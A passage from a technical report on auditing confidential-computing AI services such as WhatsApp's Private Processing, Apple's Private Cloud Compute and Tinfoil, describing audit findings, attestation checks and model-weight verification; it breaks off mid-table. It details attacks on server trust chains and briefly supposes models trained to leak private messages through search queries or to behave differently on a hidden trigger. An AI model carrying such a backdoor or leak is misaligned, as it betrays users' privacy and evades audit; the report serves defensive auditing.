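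NCC Group found the same unmeasured file but rated the risk as low. Its consultants considered the file's intended purpose and concluded that someone could change network addresses and ports without detection. Trail of Bits examined what else the file could be used for and found a way to take over the machine. Auditors can easily underestimate the danger of an input if they consider only its intended purpose.

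NCC Group initially recommended that attestation cover the machine's full configuration. But these settings describe Meta's internal network and can change quickly, so a fixed measurement would be impractical. Restricting their values was a reasonable compromise, although its safety depends on how the programs in the CVM use those values.

### Hardware tables that contain code

On most PCs and servers, the operating system gets the hardware information it needs from ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface) tables. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up each device.

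Hess and colleagues used this feature to get code into a CVM (finding TOB-WAPI-17). They created a table for a nonexistent device, with a set-up program that wrote the value DEADBEEF to a chosen memory address. After the CVM booted, they read that address from inside it and found DEADBEEF. The CVM's memory encryption didn't prevent this because the CVM's own kernel ran the program.

A real attacker could use the same method to read messages or encryption keys, or to run more code. The launch digest would again be unchanged, because the tables weren't part of the memory that the Secure Processor measured.

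Meta replaced the firmware with a version based on Stage 0, a small open-source program from Google's Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected digest of the tables, and the firmware checks the tables that the hypervisor supplies against it. To use different tables, Meta has to publish a new launch digest in the log.

The public record still contains only a digest of the tables, so Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish the tables themselves and the command that generates them.

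### Patch levels reported by the firmware itself

AMD sometimes fixes security holes in the Secure Processor's firmware, so WhatsApp requires a minimum patch level. The attestation report includes the patch level, but the firmware being checked writes that report. An attacker who has taken over old firmware can therefore enter the newest patch level.

AMD's design includes a protection against this. AMD puts a secret in each chip during manufacture. The Secure Processor combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware and related components to derive the key that signs reports, so the key changes with every patch level. AMD issues a certificate for each key, listing the versions the key belongs to.

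Firmware can derive the keys for patch levels below its own but not for higher ones, so if old firmware puts a higher patch level in a report, it can't sign the report with the key for that level.

WhatsApp's app didn't benefit from this protection because it checked only the patch level in the report and never compared it with the one in the certificate. In finding TOB-WAPI-8, an engineer takes a chip with old firmware and uses a flaw disclosed in 2021 to load malicious firmware. The chip then signs a report with the genuine image's measurement, the latest patch level and the engineer's own public key, but its certificate still lists the old patch level.

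Meta's fix makes the app and the CVMs compare them on every connection. According to Trail of Bits, the app also enforces minimum patch levels that Meta sets in its source code.

Bakos Lang and colleagues give an example of why this matters. Researchers had recently found a way to forge updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside AMD's main processor cores. The flaw affected updates loaded while the processor was running, but not those that the Secure Processor loads before start-up, which determine the signing key. An app can therefore refuse vulnerable chips by requiring a key for a patch level that fixes the flaw.

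The check is less useful against an attacker who breaks into the Secure Processor's bootloader, the program that loads its firmware. Hess and colleagues warn that such a break-in may also expose the chip's keys for all future patch levels.

### Reports that never went out of date

The early version of Private Processing had no nonce, so a CVM could use the same key pair, certificate and report for any number of connections. Anyone who stole the private key could then impersonate that CVM from then on (finding TOB-WAPI-7).

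In the auditors' scenario, Meta engineers who can't access the production servers buy their own AMD processor. They boot the genuine WhatsApp image on it and attack its memory with a malicious memory device until they obtain the private key. The chip has already signed an accurate report for that key.

The engineers then install an ordinary computer in Meta's network between the phones and the real service. This computer presents the stolen certificate to each phone, decrypts the messages, and copies them for the engineers. It then forwards the messages to a genuine CVM over a second connection, so the user still gets a normal summary.

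Some attacks on a processor are unreliable or take millions of attempts, so they would be hard to repeat for every conversation on a live server. Without a nonce, an attacker only had to succeed once, which is much easier to do in a laboratory.

Meta now includes the phone's nonce in every report, and the phone rejects any report with the wrong nonce. To impersonate a CVM, an attacker needs a new signed report for each connection, and so must keep control of a chip or its signing key.

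Trail of Bits recommends that other developers go further and tie the report to the handshake transcript, the record of the messages both sides exchange to set up a connection. This would cover the server's part of the exchange as well as the phone's.

heise describes the lack of freshness as a failure to check whether the software was up to date. That was a separate flaw, which both audits also found: transparency proofs never expired. A nonce shows that the chip signed the report for this connection, but the image may still be a year old. An expiry date rules out the old image, but it doesn't stop someone from replaying a report for a current one.

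### Auditing what the digest leaves out

A matching digest covers only what the machine measured, so an auditor has to examine the unmeasured inputs as well as the measured code. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat anything outside the measured boot process as potentially hostile.

One way to do this is to go through the measured code, list every place where it accepts something from the host, and find out what limits each input. For Private Processing, the list would include at least these:

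| Input from the host | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Root file system | It must match a digest in the measured first file system |
| ACPI tables | They must match a digest that the launch digest covers |
| Containers, prompts and model weights | Each needs a valid transparency proof |
| Server settings | The CVM accepts only certain names and characters |
| Time | The CVM uses a counter that the hypervisor can't influence, set at boot from an authenticated time service |
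| Input and output ports | The kernel allows only ports on a fixed list |
| Network cards | The image contains rules that block them |

The last entry comes from NCC Group's audit. The hypervisor could attach a virtual network card, and the CVM would switch it on automatically, giving an attacker a way to send data out.

A filter is a weaker limit than a required digest, which leaves the host no choice over an input's contents. The host can still choose among the values a filter permits, so the auditor has to check that all of them are safe. Auditors with limited time should probably start with the filters.

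A digest can also leave out part of the file it appears to cover. For private artifacts, such as model weights and prompts, Meta hashed each file in a folder, put the digests in order of file name, and hashed the result. The names themselves weren't included. Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones:

```
summarize_long_conversations.json     LONG PROMPT
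summarize_short_conversations.json    SHORT PROMPT
```

An engineer could rename the files without changing their order:

```
ignored.json                          LONG PROMPT
summarize_long_conversations.json     SHORT PROMPT
```

Both folders have the same digest, but the second makes the CVM use the short prompt for long conversations. This example is fairly harmless. In a more serious version, an attacker would hide a malicious file among the model's weights under a name that the CVM ignores, so that reviewers pay it little attention, and later rename it so that the CVM loads it.

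Meta had not fixed this by August 2025. It argued that private artifacts can't contain code that the CVM would run, and its switch to a safer file format for model weights supports that. Still, Meta could remove the problem by packing each folder into a single archive file that preserves the names, as the auditors recommended.

The measurement also describes the software only when the machine loads it. Users' requests arrive later and can't be measured in advance. If a malicious request exploits a bug and takes over the orchestrator, the launch digest stays the same. Each CVM serves several users, so the attacker might then read other people's messages. Meta regularly restarts all its CVMs, which limits how long an intruder can stay in one, but only a code review can find the bug.

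Testing can find flaws that reading the code misses. Hess and colleagues booted Meta's images with modified hypervisors, disks and initial file systems, and sent many malformed inputs from the host to the CVM. Trail of Bits says Meta could have caught many of the 28 issues itself by testing what happened when a component misbehaved. Outsiders can repeat such tests only if they can boot the images, so the auditors urged Meta to release tools for running them on public cloud services.

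## What the user's device checks and what it records

An audit of public code protects a user only if the user's device refuses to send messages to servers running any other code. For example, an auditor's review of all the source code behind binary 91c0 doesn't help a journalist whose phone will also send messages to a server running a different binary, 5e1f. The device has to refuse before it sends anything, because every other computer on the route belongs to the operator or one of its suppliers.

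The device also receives the best evidence of which software the operator ran. If the log contains three unexpired versions of an image, it can't show which one handled the journalist's request. The phone received a signed report from the processor of the server that handled it, and an auditor can examine that report later if the phone keeps it.

### The rules in WhatsApp's app

WhatsApp's app can't rely on the server for the facts it uses to judge the server. Meta therefore builds these trust anchors into the app:

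- AMD's root key, which the app uses to check that a report comes from a genuine AMD chip
- lists of intermediate AMD certificates that AMD has revoked
- minimum patch levels for the chip's firmware and microcode
- permitted settings for the CVM and the machine it runs on
- Cloudflare's public key, which the app uses to check transparency proofs

The list contains no image digests. If it did, Meta would have to update the app whenever it released a new image, which it does about once a week. Instead, the app accepts any digest that Cloudflare has signed, provided the artifact meets five conditions:

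1. It belongs to a namespace that the app trusts.
2. Its proof hasn't expired under the rules for that namespace, according to a trusted clock.
3. The proof has a valid signature from a trusted key.
4. The app has a valid revocation list.
5. The artifact isn't on that list.

The namespace shows what an artifact is for. For example, the orchestrator's base image belongs to `prod.pc.orchestrator.cvm` and the language model to `prod.pc.predictor.llm`. Phones connect only to orchestrators, so the app refuses a server that presents a predictor's image, even if the image is genuine and its proof is current. The app's policy also lists the artifacts that need proofs, so a server can't hide its container by leaving out the container's proof.

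The fourth condition prevents a similar trick. Without it, a server running a revoked image could simply send no revocation list.

These rules make Cloudflare's signature very important to users, but Cloudflare's contract is with Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that users ultimately depend on Cloudflare fearing the damage to its reputation if it were caught helping with an attack.

### Expiry and revocation

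Proofs stay valid for weeks for machine images and for months for models, because Meta releases new images weekly with the latest kernel fixes but updates models irregularly. The app measures an artifact's age from the timestamp in Cloudflare's signature.

Expiry is too slow if Meta discovers that it has released a dangerous image. Updating the app's built-in rules is also slow, since an update can take up to three months to reach users' phones, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues. The revocation list works faster. Meta reissues it every three hours with a signature valid for 24 hours, and the server sends it to the phone along with the server's attestation.

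Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 09:00 on Monday. At 10:00 Meta finds a security flaw in an image and adds the image to the noon list. An attacker who controls a server can keep sending the 09:00 list, which phones accept until 09:00 on Tuesday.

Publishing lists more often would barely shorten this delay, because the attacker can still use the last list from before the discovery. A shorter validity period would reduce the delay, but it would also make the service more fragile. Meta can currently miss seven lists in a row before phones start refusing its servers.

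### Rules for machines the phone doesn't contact

The phone checks the orchestrator, which then checks the predictors. If the orchestrator's policy were out of date, it might send messages to a predictor that the phone would have refused. To prevent this, the phone includes its own policy in each request, and the orchestrator combines that policy with its own under what Meta calls the "most restrictive policy".

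The orchestrator uses the later of the two times and the higher of the two minimum patch levels. It accepts a log's signing key only if the phone trusts that key too. With some invented values, the result might be:

| Rule | Phone | Orchestrator | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date | 20 December | 2 December | 20 December |
| Minimum microcode patch level | 72 | 75 | 75 |
| Trusted log keys | A | A and B | A |

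A predictor whose proof expired on 10 December fails this policy, although it would have passed by the orchestrator's clock alone. To make the orchestrator accept an expired predictor, an attacker has to set back both clocks. However, a phone whose clock is months fast will cause the orchestrator to reject genuine predictors, which interrupts the service but exposes no messages.

In its 2025 review, when a malicious host could still control the CVM's clock, NCC Group suggested using the phone's time. The messages come from the phone, so letting it set the time doesn't give any new party power over them. Meta has since given CVMs a more trustworthy clock but still uses the phone's time as a second source.

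### Checks missing from the early app

NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries mostly by reading source code, including the app's. At the time, each transparency proof contained a version number, a namespace, a timestamp, an epoch and a digest. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the app verified Cloudflare's signature and compared the digest with the server's measurement, but ignored the timestamp and namespace.

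Proofs never expired because the timestamp was ignored. NCC Group rated this a medium risk, the highest rating it gave any finding.

Because the app ignored the namespace, it could send private messages to the wrong service. Suppose Meta later built another service in TEEs that handled public data and logged every request. Its images would have valid proofs from Cloudflare. An attacker who controlled the network could redirect WhatsApp's requests to that service, which would log people's private messages.

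A third flaw made the log optional. The app checked a transparency proof if the server sent one, and otherwise noted that there was no proof and continued with the connection. An insider could therefore run a modified image without logging it by leaving out the proof. The code already had a comment with instructions for developers to remove this exception.

NCC Group rated the missing-proof flaw low risk because it considered the flaw hard to exploit, although it rated the possible impact as high. The low risk rating seems lenient, given that malicious insiders are the first attackers Meta lists.

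Even a perfectly run log at Cloudflare would not have prevented any of these attacks, because the flaws were in the code that checked the proofs. Meta had fixed all three flaws by 10 April 2025. The app now refuses a server that sends no proof, and it has a separate set of trusted namespaces for each type of artifact.

The first expiry limit was 90 days for everything. That was long for machine images, since NCC Group had noted that checks on whether website-style certificates are still valid commonly use limits of about a week. Meta's current white paper gives a limit of weeks, which is a clear improvement.

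NCC Group also objected to Meta's use of the term "inclusion proof" for a log without a Merkle tree. The term still appears in the threat table of Meta's current white paper.

### How Apple's devices choose servers

Apple's devices enforce a similar rule through encryption. A device asks Apple's load balancer for servers and receives a small group that are probably ready to handle the request. The device encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately with each acceptable server's public key.

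The user's device accepts a server only if the server's measurements match a release in the public log and it has a certificate that Apple issues after inspecting the hardware. A server running unlogged software might receive the encrypted request, but it wouldn't have the key to read it.

Some requests involve more than one server. PCC servers check other servers' attestations for the user's device, much as WhatsApp's orchestrator checks predictors. Apple's Security Guide for PCC has a chapter on this "transitive trust". The chapter is listed with a one-line summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies and documents.

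Researchers can examine the rules on Apple's devices more easily than those in WhatsApp's app. Apple has published the source code of `privatecloudcomputed`, the background program that enforces the rules, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. WhatsApp's app isn't open source. Meta considers the app's code publicly available because anyone can download the finished app, but Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that checking the app's behaviour from the download would take significant work.

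### What WhatsApp's transparency report contains

WhatsApp users can export a record of their requests to Private Processing. This feature is off by default. Once a user has turned it on, the app can create a report on the phone, and the user chooses where to save it. Meta lists these main fields:

| Subject | Fields |
|---|---|
| The request | Type, ID, time, app version, language and region, time zone, country code of the phone number, and the part of WhatsApp that sent the request |
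| The conversation | Messages sent, type and name of conversation, web search consent, and the response |
| The server | Attestation report, AMD's certificate chain, and digests of shared artifacts such as the list of trending topics |
| The log | Cloudflare's signature and its time, epoch, namespace, and a version field for the cryptographic methods |

The report covers every TEE that processed the data, including those the phone didn't contact directly. It also shows the exact text of any web searches, which matters because search queries leave the TEE unencrypted and pass through Meta's ordinary servers on their way to the search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries.

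A researcher could compare an exported report with the log like this:

1. Use AMD's certificates to check the signature on the attestation report.
2. Take the launch digest and the image ID from the attestation report, join them and compute the SHA-256 digest. (The app's code did this in 2025, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues.) The result should equal the digest in the transparency proof.
3. Check Cloudflare's signature on the proof.
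4. Look up the epoch in Cloudflare's public list for that namespace, and compare the digest and time.
5. Obtain the image that Meta released for that entry and compute its launch digest independently.

If everything matches, the researcher knows that a machine with a genuine AMD signing key loaded the logged image. If Cloudflare's signature is valid but the public list shows a different digest for that epoch, the researcher has detected a split view and has the signature as proof.

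The researcher would ideally collect reports from many people, but each report contains private messages. Volunteers can delete the conversation fields before sharing a report, because the signatures from AMD and Cloudflare don't cover those fields.

Those fields are also weaker evidence, because nothing outside the app confirms them. The app fills in the latest available version of each message, redacts messages no longer available, and leaves out locked chats, so the report may differ from what the phone sent at the time.

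The report may also omit connections the app refused, which would interest an auditor most. In the code that NCC Group reviewed, the app saved attestation data for the report only after the server had passed the app's checks. If the app refused a server running 5e1f, the report would contain no attestation from that server. Keeping failed attestations would give researchers evidence of attempted attacks.

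### Whether one phone's record applies to others

A researcher's own report is good evidence about the journalist's server only if the operator can't tell their phones apart. Otherwise, the operator could send researchers to uncompromised servers and the journalist to a compromised one.

Both companies try to prevent this by hiding who is making a request. A relay run by an outside company removes the phone's internet address before the request reaches the operator. To prove that it is entitled to use the service, the phone presents a credential that doesn't identify the user. Apple says its load balancer therefore can't send particular people's requests to particular servers.

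WhatsApp's relay belongs to Fastly, an internet infrastructure company. In early 2025, the app fetched the encryption settings for this route from Meta. NCC Group warned that Meta could give one group of users unusual settings and then recognise their requests. Fastly now distributes the settings, and the app checks their signature and expiry date.

For some WhatsApp features, the phone stops using the relay once the system has chosen a server and connects directly, which may reveal the phone's IP address to Meta. Meta says it still prevents targeting by choosing later connections at random, limiting retries, and requiring a minimum number of servers to choose from.

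### The Apple Intelligence Report

Apple's devices can also export a record. Daring Fireball's *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025) reproduces Apple's instructions. The user opens the privacy settings, chooses a report covering the last 15 minutes or seven days, and exports a file called `Apple_Intelligence_Report.json`, which any text reader can open.

The report lists requests that the device sent to PCC. It may be empty if the device has sent none since the user last changed the duration, so a researcher should choose the duration first and then make a request that needs PCC. Heise's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* notes that the report often remains empty. Apple's devices handle many requests themselves, so an empty report isn't evidence that the device left requests out.

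To help compare the device's report with the log, Apple provides research tools that list the log's releases, check the log's consistency and download the matching binaries. An appendix to Apple's Security Guide covers the data in the report.

### An app that skips the checks

Meta writes the app that enforces WhatsApp's rules, so an update could remove the third condition and let the journalist's phone connect to a server without valid proof. A malicious app wouldn't need Private Processing, since it can already read the messages on the phone. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe an altered app that secretly forwards messages or presses the summary button by itself.

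NCC Group treated this risk as outside its review because it affects all of WhatsApp. That is reasonable, since end-to-end encryption also depends on the app. But users still have to trust Meta to some extent, however secure Private Processing's servers are.

The main defences are app stores and code signing. They help users avoid fake copies of WhatsApp, although Android users can also install apps from elsewhere. They don't protect users from an update that Meta has signed. NCC Group found no mechanism that checks the app's integrity while it runs.

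The transparency report can't show whether the app is honest either, because the app itself writes the report. A dishonest app couldn't forge AMD's or Cloudflare's signatures, but it could send the messages to a genuine server, record that connection accurately, and send a second copy elsewhere.

Binary transparency would apply the same kind of public log to the app itself. Meta would log the digest of every release, and phones would install only releases in the log. To give the journalist a special version, Meta would have to list it publicly, where researchers could notice it and ask for a copy. They could then check whether it still contained the right trust anchors and enforced all five conditions.

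Google already runs a log for the operating system on its Pixel phones. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains that each entry contains a digest representing the system images for one version. Anyone checking a phone can look for its version in the log, using the usual inclusion and consistency proofs. This log doesn't cover WhatsApp's app.

The check on an app's code has to happen outside the app, since an altered app could approve itself. On an iPhone, Apple's operating system could check WhatsApp, so Meta would need Apple's help to get an altered version past the check. Apple's own PCC software is harder to check this way because Apple also makes the operating system. Outside researchers would need to extract the software from their devices and compare it with the transparency log.

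App stores often tailor an app to each type of phone, so two legitimate copies of the same release can have different digests. The developer or the store would have to log every variant.

Websites are even harder to check, since a server can send different code each time someone opens a page. In 2022 Meta released Code Verify, a browser extension that checks WhatsApp's web version by comparing the page's code with a digest held by Cloudflare.

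## What is published and what stays private

Suppose the journalist's transparency report shows that a server running binary 91c0 handled a request, and the log contains the same digest. How much a researcher can then learn about what 91c0 does with people's messages depends on what the operator has published.

### From a digest to source that anyone can rebuild

An outsider who has only the digests can tell from a new one in the log that there is a new release, but not whether that release corrects a spelling mistake or copies every message.

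With the binary, the researcher can confirm that the file's hash is 91c0, then use a disassembler to translate the machine instructions into a form people can read. The work is slow because compilers usually discard comments and many of the names in the source. The researcher can also run the program, send it test messages, and watch which files it writes and which computers it contacts. Comparing two releases narrows the search to the parts that changed.

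Source code is much easier to read, but the program in service may not have been built from it. Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, an online guide, notes that "the source looks fine" and "the binary matches the source" are different statements. Its example is OpenHCL, a layer of system software in Microsoft's cloud. Anyone can read OpenHCL's source, but the guide ranks it well below software that outsiders can rebuild. It ranks most cloud companies' firmware lower still, at "blind trust".

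If the source builds reproducibly, the researcher can rebuild it and confirm the match. Practical CoCo also lists two weaker kinds of evidence. Several parties can vouch for the match, so that all of them would have to collude to fake it, or a build service can sign a provenance statement.

A published binary can be better evidence than published source code. The source might belong to a different program, whereas a file with the digest 91c0 is certainly the one in the log. The subtitle of *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, calls remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds. That is fair if the operator publishes only digests, because a matching measurement then proves only that the server runs some unknown program. But it is too strong if the operator publishes binaries, as Apple's experience shows.

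### Apple's images and research tools

Apple promised in 2024 to publish every production image of PCC within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The promise covers the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. Apple also said the images would include unencrypted copies of its bootloader and its security processor's firmware, which it had never provided for any of its platforms.

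Apple publishes source code for only some components, under a licence that limits its use. It has released the program that enforces the rules on users' devices, the code that creates and checks attestations, the code that filters the logs a server may send out, and the code for its research tools. Outsiders can't rebuild a whole image from these parts, so they have to examine the rest as binaries.

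The Virtual Research Environment makes that easier. A researcher can choose a release from the log, download it and boot it in a virtual machine. Only the boot process and the kernel differ from the original release, and the environment includes a virtual version of the security processor. Researchers can send requests to demonstration models, attach a debugger and modify the software. The environment requires a Mac with an Apple processor and at least 16 GB of memory.

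A researcher could test Apple's promise that servers delete each request after answering it. The researcher would send a message containing a made-up word, wait for the reply, and search the virtual machine's memory and disk for that word. Finding the word would be stronger evidence against the promise than its absence would be for it, since another kind of request might leave traces.

The contents list of Apple's Security Guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, also includes a technique called shadow tunneling, which lets researchers replace PCC applications with proxies they control. They can make the proxies behave in any way they like and study how the rest of the system responds when one part misbehaves. Trail of Bits did similar tests on WhatsApp's system, but as a contracted auditor.

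The flaw that Sentry reported in July 2026 shows the value of publishing both binaries and source. It was in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. According to Sentry, a function meant to validate part of the server's configuration was empty in the published source. The researcher could read that code and then test a real image in the research environment without having to rebuild the image, which nobody outside Apple could have done.

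Apple pays for such findings according to what the researcher demonstrates:

| Demonstrated attack on PCC | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running unsigned code with any privileges, from a remote position | $1,000,000 |
| Reaching users' request data, from a remote position | $250,000 |
| Reaching users' request data, from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code, from a privileged position in the network | $100,000 |
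| Data disclosure caused by a mistake in deployment or configuration | $50,000 |

These maximums are the same as in 2024, when Apple described them as comparable to its iPhone rewards. Its highest iPhone reward is now $2 million before bonuses, twice the highest for PCC. The $100,000 reward for finding a way to run unattested code seems low, because an attacker who can do that defeats the purpose of the log.

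Publication also attracts bad reports. In August, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Apple had limited the number of open bounty reports because unvalidated AI findings had flooded its review queue. The cap could delay credible reports too. But AI also makes binaries easier to examine, so publishing images is probably more useful than it was in 2024.

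The research environment can't reproduce everything in a data centre, because a virtual machine on a Mac lacks the server's hardware and surrounding network. When Apple announced in June 2026 that some PCC work would move to Google's cloud, it promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode through the bounty programme. It also promised to publish all the binaries and provide public research tools for the new system. The protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview, and details of the research programme would follow later in the year.

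### Meta's auditable and private artifacts

Meta sorts the artifacts in Private Processing into five types. It classes binaries, revocation lists and the identities of authorised servers as "auditable", so it releases them to eligible researchers. It promises that researchers can inspect these artifacts and reproduce their role in near-production conditions. Models are private, as are system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. Meta says the private set contains no code, binaries or executables.

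That line is sensible, but some of the twelve namespaces in the log are hard to classify. One holds thresholds for "integrity checks" and another an "integrity database", and neither clearly fits any of the five types. A third holds the language model's "runtime kernel cache". In this context, kernels are usually small GPU programs, and if the cache contains compiled ones, it is auditable under Meta's own rule.

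Meta archives each new artifact for researchers before submitting its digest to Cloudflare, so there is a copy to release later. The archive belongs to Meta, so researchers depend on the company to keep every file and hand it over. But they can detect a substituted file, because its digest won't match the one in Cloudflare's list.

Because Meta decides who is eligible, an independent researcher may be reluctant to publish harsh criticism. Meta already intends outsiders to examine the binaries, so it could reduce that reluctance by releasing them to everyone, as Apple does.

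### Google's ledger

Google's documentation for Private AI Compute links to instructions for using its published ledger of digests and to the rules of its bug bounty programme.

It also links to public source code for some building blocks, including Oak's code for secure sessions and a library for anonymous tokens. Researchers can look for flaws in that code, but they can't tell from a digest whether a given release contains the public version, an older one or a modified one. To find out, they need the binary, or source code from which they can rebuild it.

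### An audit that needs no permission

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, publishes enough for an outsider to follow the whole chain. Customers' requests go to a CVM called the router, which passes each one to another CVM that runs the chosen model. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes the files and commands an auditor needs.

Each model has a public repository on GitHub. A file in it called `tinfoil-config.yml` specifies the model weights, the containers and the version of the CVM image. When Tinfoil tags a new release, an automatic GitHub workflow calculates the measurements to expect from the hardware, signs them and records them in Sigstore's log. The audit then goes like this:

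| Step | Input | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the release's signature and log entry | The signed Sigstore bundle on the release page | The repository's GitHub workflow produced these expected measurements and logged them |
| 2. Rebuild the CVM image and compute its measurement | Public source code and `tinfoil-config.yml` | The logged measurement belongs to the public code and this configuration |
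| 3. Package the model weights again | The stated version of the weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models | The release specifies exactly the weights that the model's developer published |
| 4. Verify the router | The router's attestation report and its own release | A genuine processor started the logged router software, and the connection ends inside that CVM |
| 5. Download the router's list of model CVMs over that connection | The list of releases, measurements and keys | The verified router has checked each CVM on the list |
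| 6. Send a request and read the reply's `Tinfoil-Enclave` header | The header and the list from step 5 | The router attributes this reply to a particular CVM on the list |

Steps 1 to 3 use only public files, so the auditor can download them and work offline. Step 2 matters because, as Tinfoil acknowledges, the log proves which binary GitHub built but not that the binary matches the published source. The auditor should also repeat the first two steps for the router, which reads every request.

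Step 4 takes one command:

```
tinfoil attestation verify -e ROUTER_HOSTNAME -r tinfoilsh/confidential-model-router
```

The tool checks the processor's signature, the measurement and the connection's key, much as WhatsApp's app does. It takes the expected measurement from the release's Sigstore bundle. Tinfoil wrote the tool, but its source code is public, so an auditor who doesn't trust Tinfoil can read the code or write a separate tool.

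Step 5 is the weakest because the auditor relies on the router to check the other machines. The model CVMs restrict incoming connections, so an outsider may not be able to verify them directly. The auditor therefore has to read the router's code and confirm that it rejects a model CVM with the wrong measurement. WhatsApp's users rely on the orchestrator in the same way.

The router's binary contains a fixed list that assigns one repository to each model. To assign a different repository, Tinfoil has to release a new router, which changes the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release from the assigned repository, so Tinfoil could log a new model release and put it into service before anyone had audited it.

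Customers can use release pinning, which is still in beta, to accept only a release they have examined. They give the software a reference such as `owner/repo@v1.2.3@sha256:DIGEST`, and it rejects any other release. Pinning the router's release doesn't pin the model's, because the router itself looks up the model's latest release.

The source code also lets an auditor check what leaves the TEE. Tinfoil's billing system is closed source and runs outside the TEE. The router sends it the customer's API key, the model's name, the time, identifiers for the request and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the request and reply. The router isn't supposed to send the text itself, and an auditor can check this from the router's code alone.

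This audit covers only what is running now. To find out what ran in September, the auditor would need older evidence, some of which is in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Whenever one of Tinfoil's CVMs starts, it obtains a website certificate containing a digest of its attestation report, and the certificate goes into those logs. But Tinfoil provides no supported tool for reconstructing an audit from these records, so the auditor would have to write one.

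Tinfoil has an advantage over Meta here because many of the models it might serve are already public, so identifying them reveals no secrets. A company that wants to keep its own model secret can publish all its code and still be unable to offer step 3.

### What a digest of secret weights proves

A server running binary 91c0 could give good summaries with one set of weights and misleading ones with another. The operator could also save money by quietly switching to a compressed version of the model. Tinfoil (2026) says that users of AI services commonly report that the same model varies in quality between providers, and sometimes within one provider over time.

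Weights need a separate check because the server loads them from disk after the hardware has taken its measurement. Tinfoil's tool for this, Modelwrap, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them. The configuration file contains the tree's 32-byte root, and the measured kernel command line contains the configuration file's digest. Changing a single weight therefore requires a new root, a new configuration file and a new measurement.

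The server then reads the weights through dm-verity, the Linux feature that also protects WhatsApp's root file system, so it can't load an altered block. If the server only checked a signature once, after downloading the weights, the host could alter the disk afterwards.

Each 4,096-byte block of the tree holds 128 digests, so the first level takes up 1/128 as much space as the weights, the next level 1/128 of that, and so on. The whole tree therefore adds 1/127, or about 0.8%, to the storage needed for the weights, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. Packaging Kimi K2, a 554 GB model, took 13 minutes 25 seconds. Loading weights from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, but they add no time once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

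If the weights are public, anyone can repackage them and compare the roots, but if they are secret, users learn only that they are getting the same model every time. Suppose WhatsApp's log contains three unexpired language models. The attestation and transparency proofs show that the server loaded one of the three, so Meta can't secretly give the journalist a fourth. But outsiders can't tell from the digests whether any of the three is accurate, biased or trained to behave differently when a particular name appears.

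Published weights are much harder to understand than published source code. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, describes machine learning models as "inherently opaque" and recommends that developers sign specific claims about them. But public weights let researchers run as many tests as they like on the exact model the service runs, without the operator knowing. If the weights are secret, researchers can only send requests through the product.

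### Prompts, filters and a possible leak

An unpublished model can also affect users' privacy, even though it contains no code. WhatsApp's web search queries, for example, leave the TEE in readable form. If the model writes those queries, it could be trained to include names or confidential details, leaking private messages even though every binary worked as published. A secret system prompt could make a model without that training do the same.

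Meta's limits on web searches would cap such a leak at 500 characters per user prompt, enough for a name, an address and a few sentences. Users can see the queries in the transparency report, but only after the service has sent them. Researchers who want to rule out this kind of leak therefore need to examine the model and the prompts as well as the code, or test many requests and read the resulting queries.

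System prompts are easier to audit than weights because they are plain text. A digest keeps a prompt secret as long as nobody can guess its text. If somebody leaks a prompt, anyone who knows exactly how Meta computes the digest can hash the text and confirm from the log that it is genuine. An outsider could also discover the contents of a very short file, such as one containing a single threshold, by hashing every likely value and checking for a match in the log.

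Private Processing may use some models as safety filters that classify requests, for example to detect prohibited uses. Even if nobody at Meta can read a request, the amount of traffic to and from the filter could reveal how it classified the request. Meta says it designed the system to prevent this. Researchers can look for this protection in the binaries, but without the filter's model and thresholds, they can't predict which requests it will refuse.

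### Attestable Audits

An operator that keeps its weights secret could still offer evidence of how the model behaves by letting an auditor test it. But the auditor would normally need a copy of the weights or would have to trust the operator to run the tests honestly. The auditor may also want to keep the test questions secret, since an operator that knew them could train the model to pass.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the tests in a TEE, so that neither side has to show its material to the other. Their design has three steps:

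1. Preparation. If the model is too large for the TEE, a TEE compresses it and signs a statement containing the digests of the full and compressed versions. This step is optional.
2. Audit. The developer and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh TEE and send it their files in encrypted form. The TEE runs the auditor's tests on the model inside a sandbox, publishes the overall score, and puts a signed statement linking the score to the digests of the model and the tests in a transparency log.
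3. Use. A TEE that serves the model includes the audit statements in its attestation. It hashes the weights it receives and shuts down if the digest is wrong. With each answer, the user gets a signed record linking the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

The user could later show that record to a regulator as evidence that an audited model had given a harmful answer. According to the text, the statement in step 2 binds the score, but the published pseudocode signs only the digests of the model and the tests. A developer who copied the pseudocode literally would leave the score unsigned, so somebody could change it.

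The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. One tested general knowledge with multiple-choice questions (MMLU), one tested summaries of news articles (XSum), and one tested whether the model gave toxic replies (ToxicChat). They compared the enclave with ordinary machines:

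| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct multiple-choice answers | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
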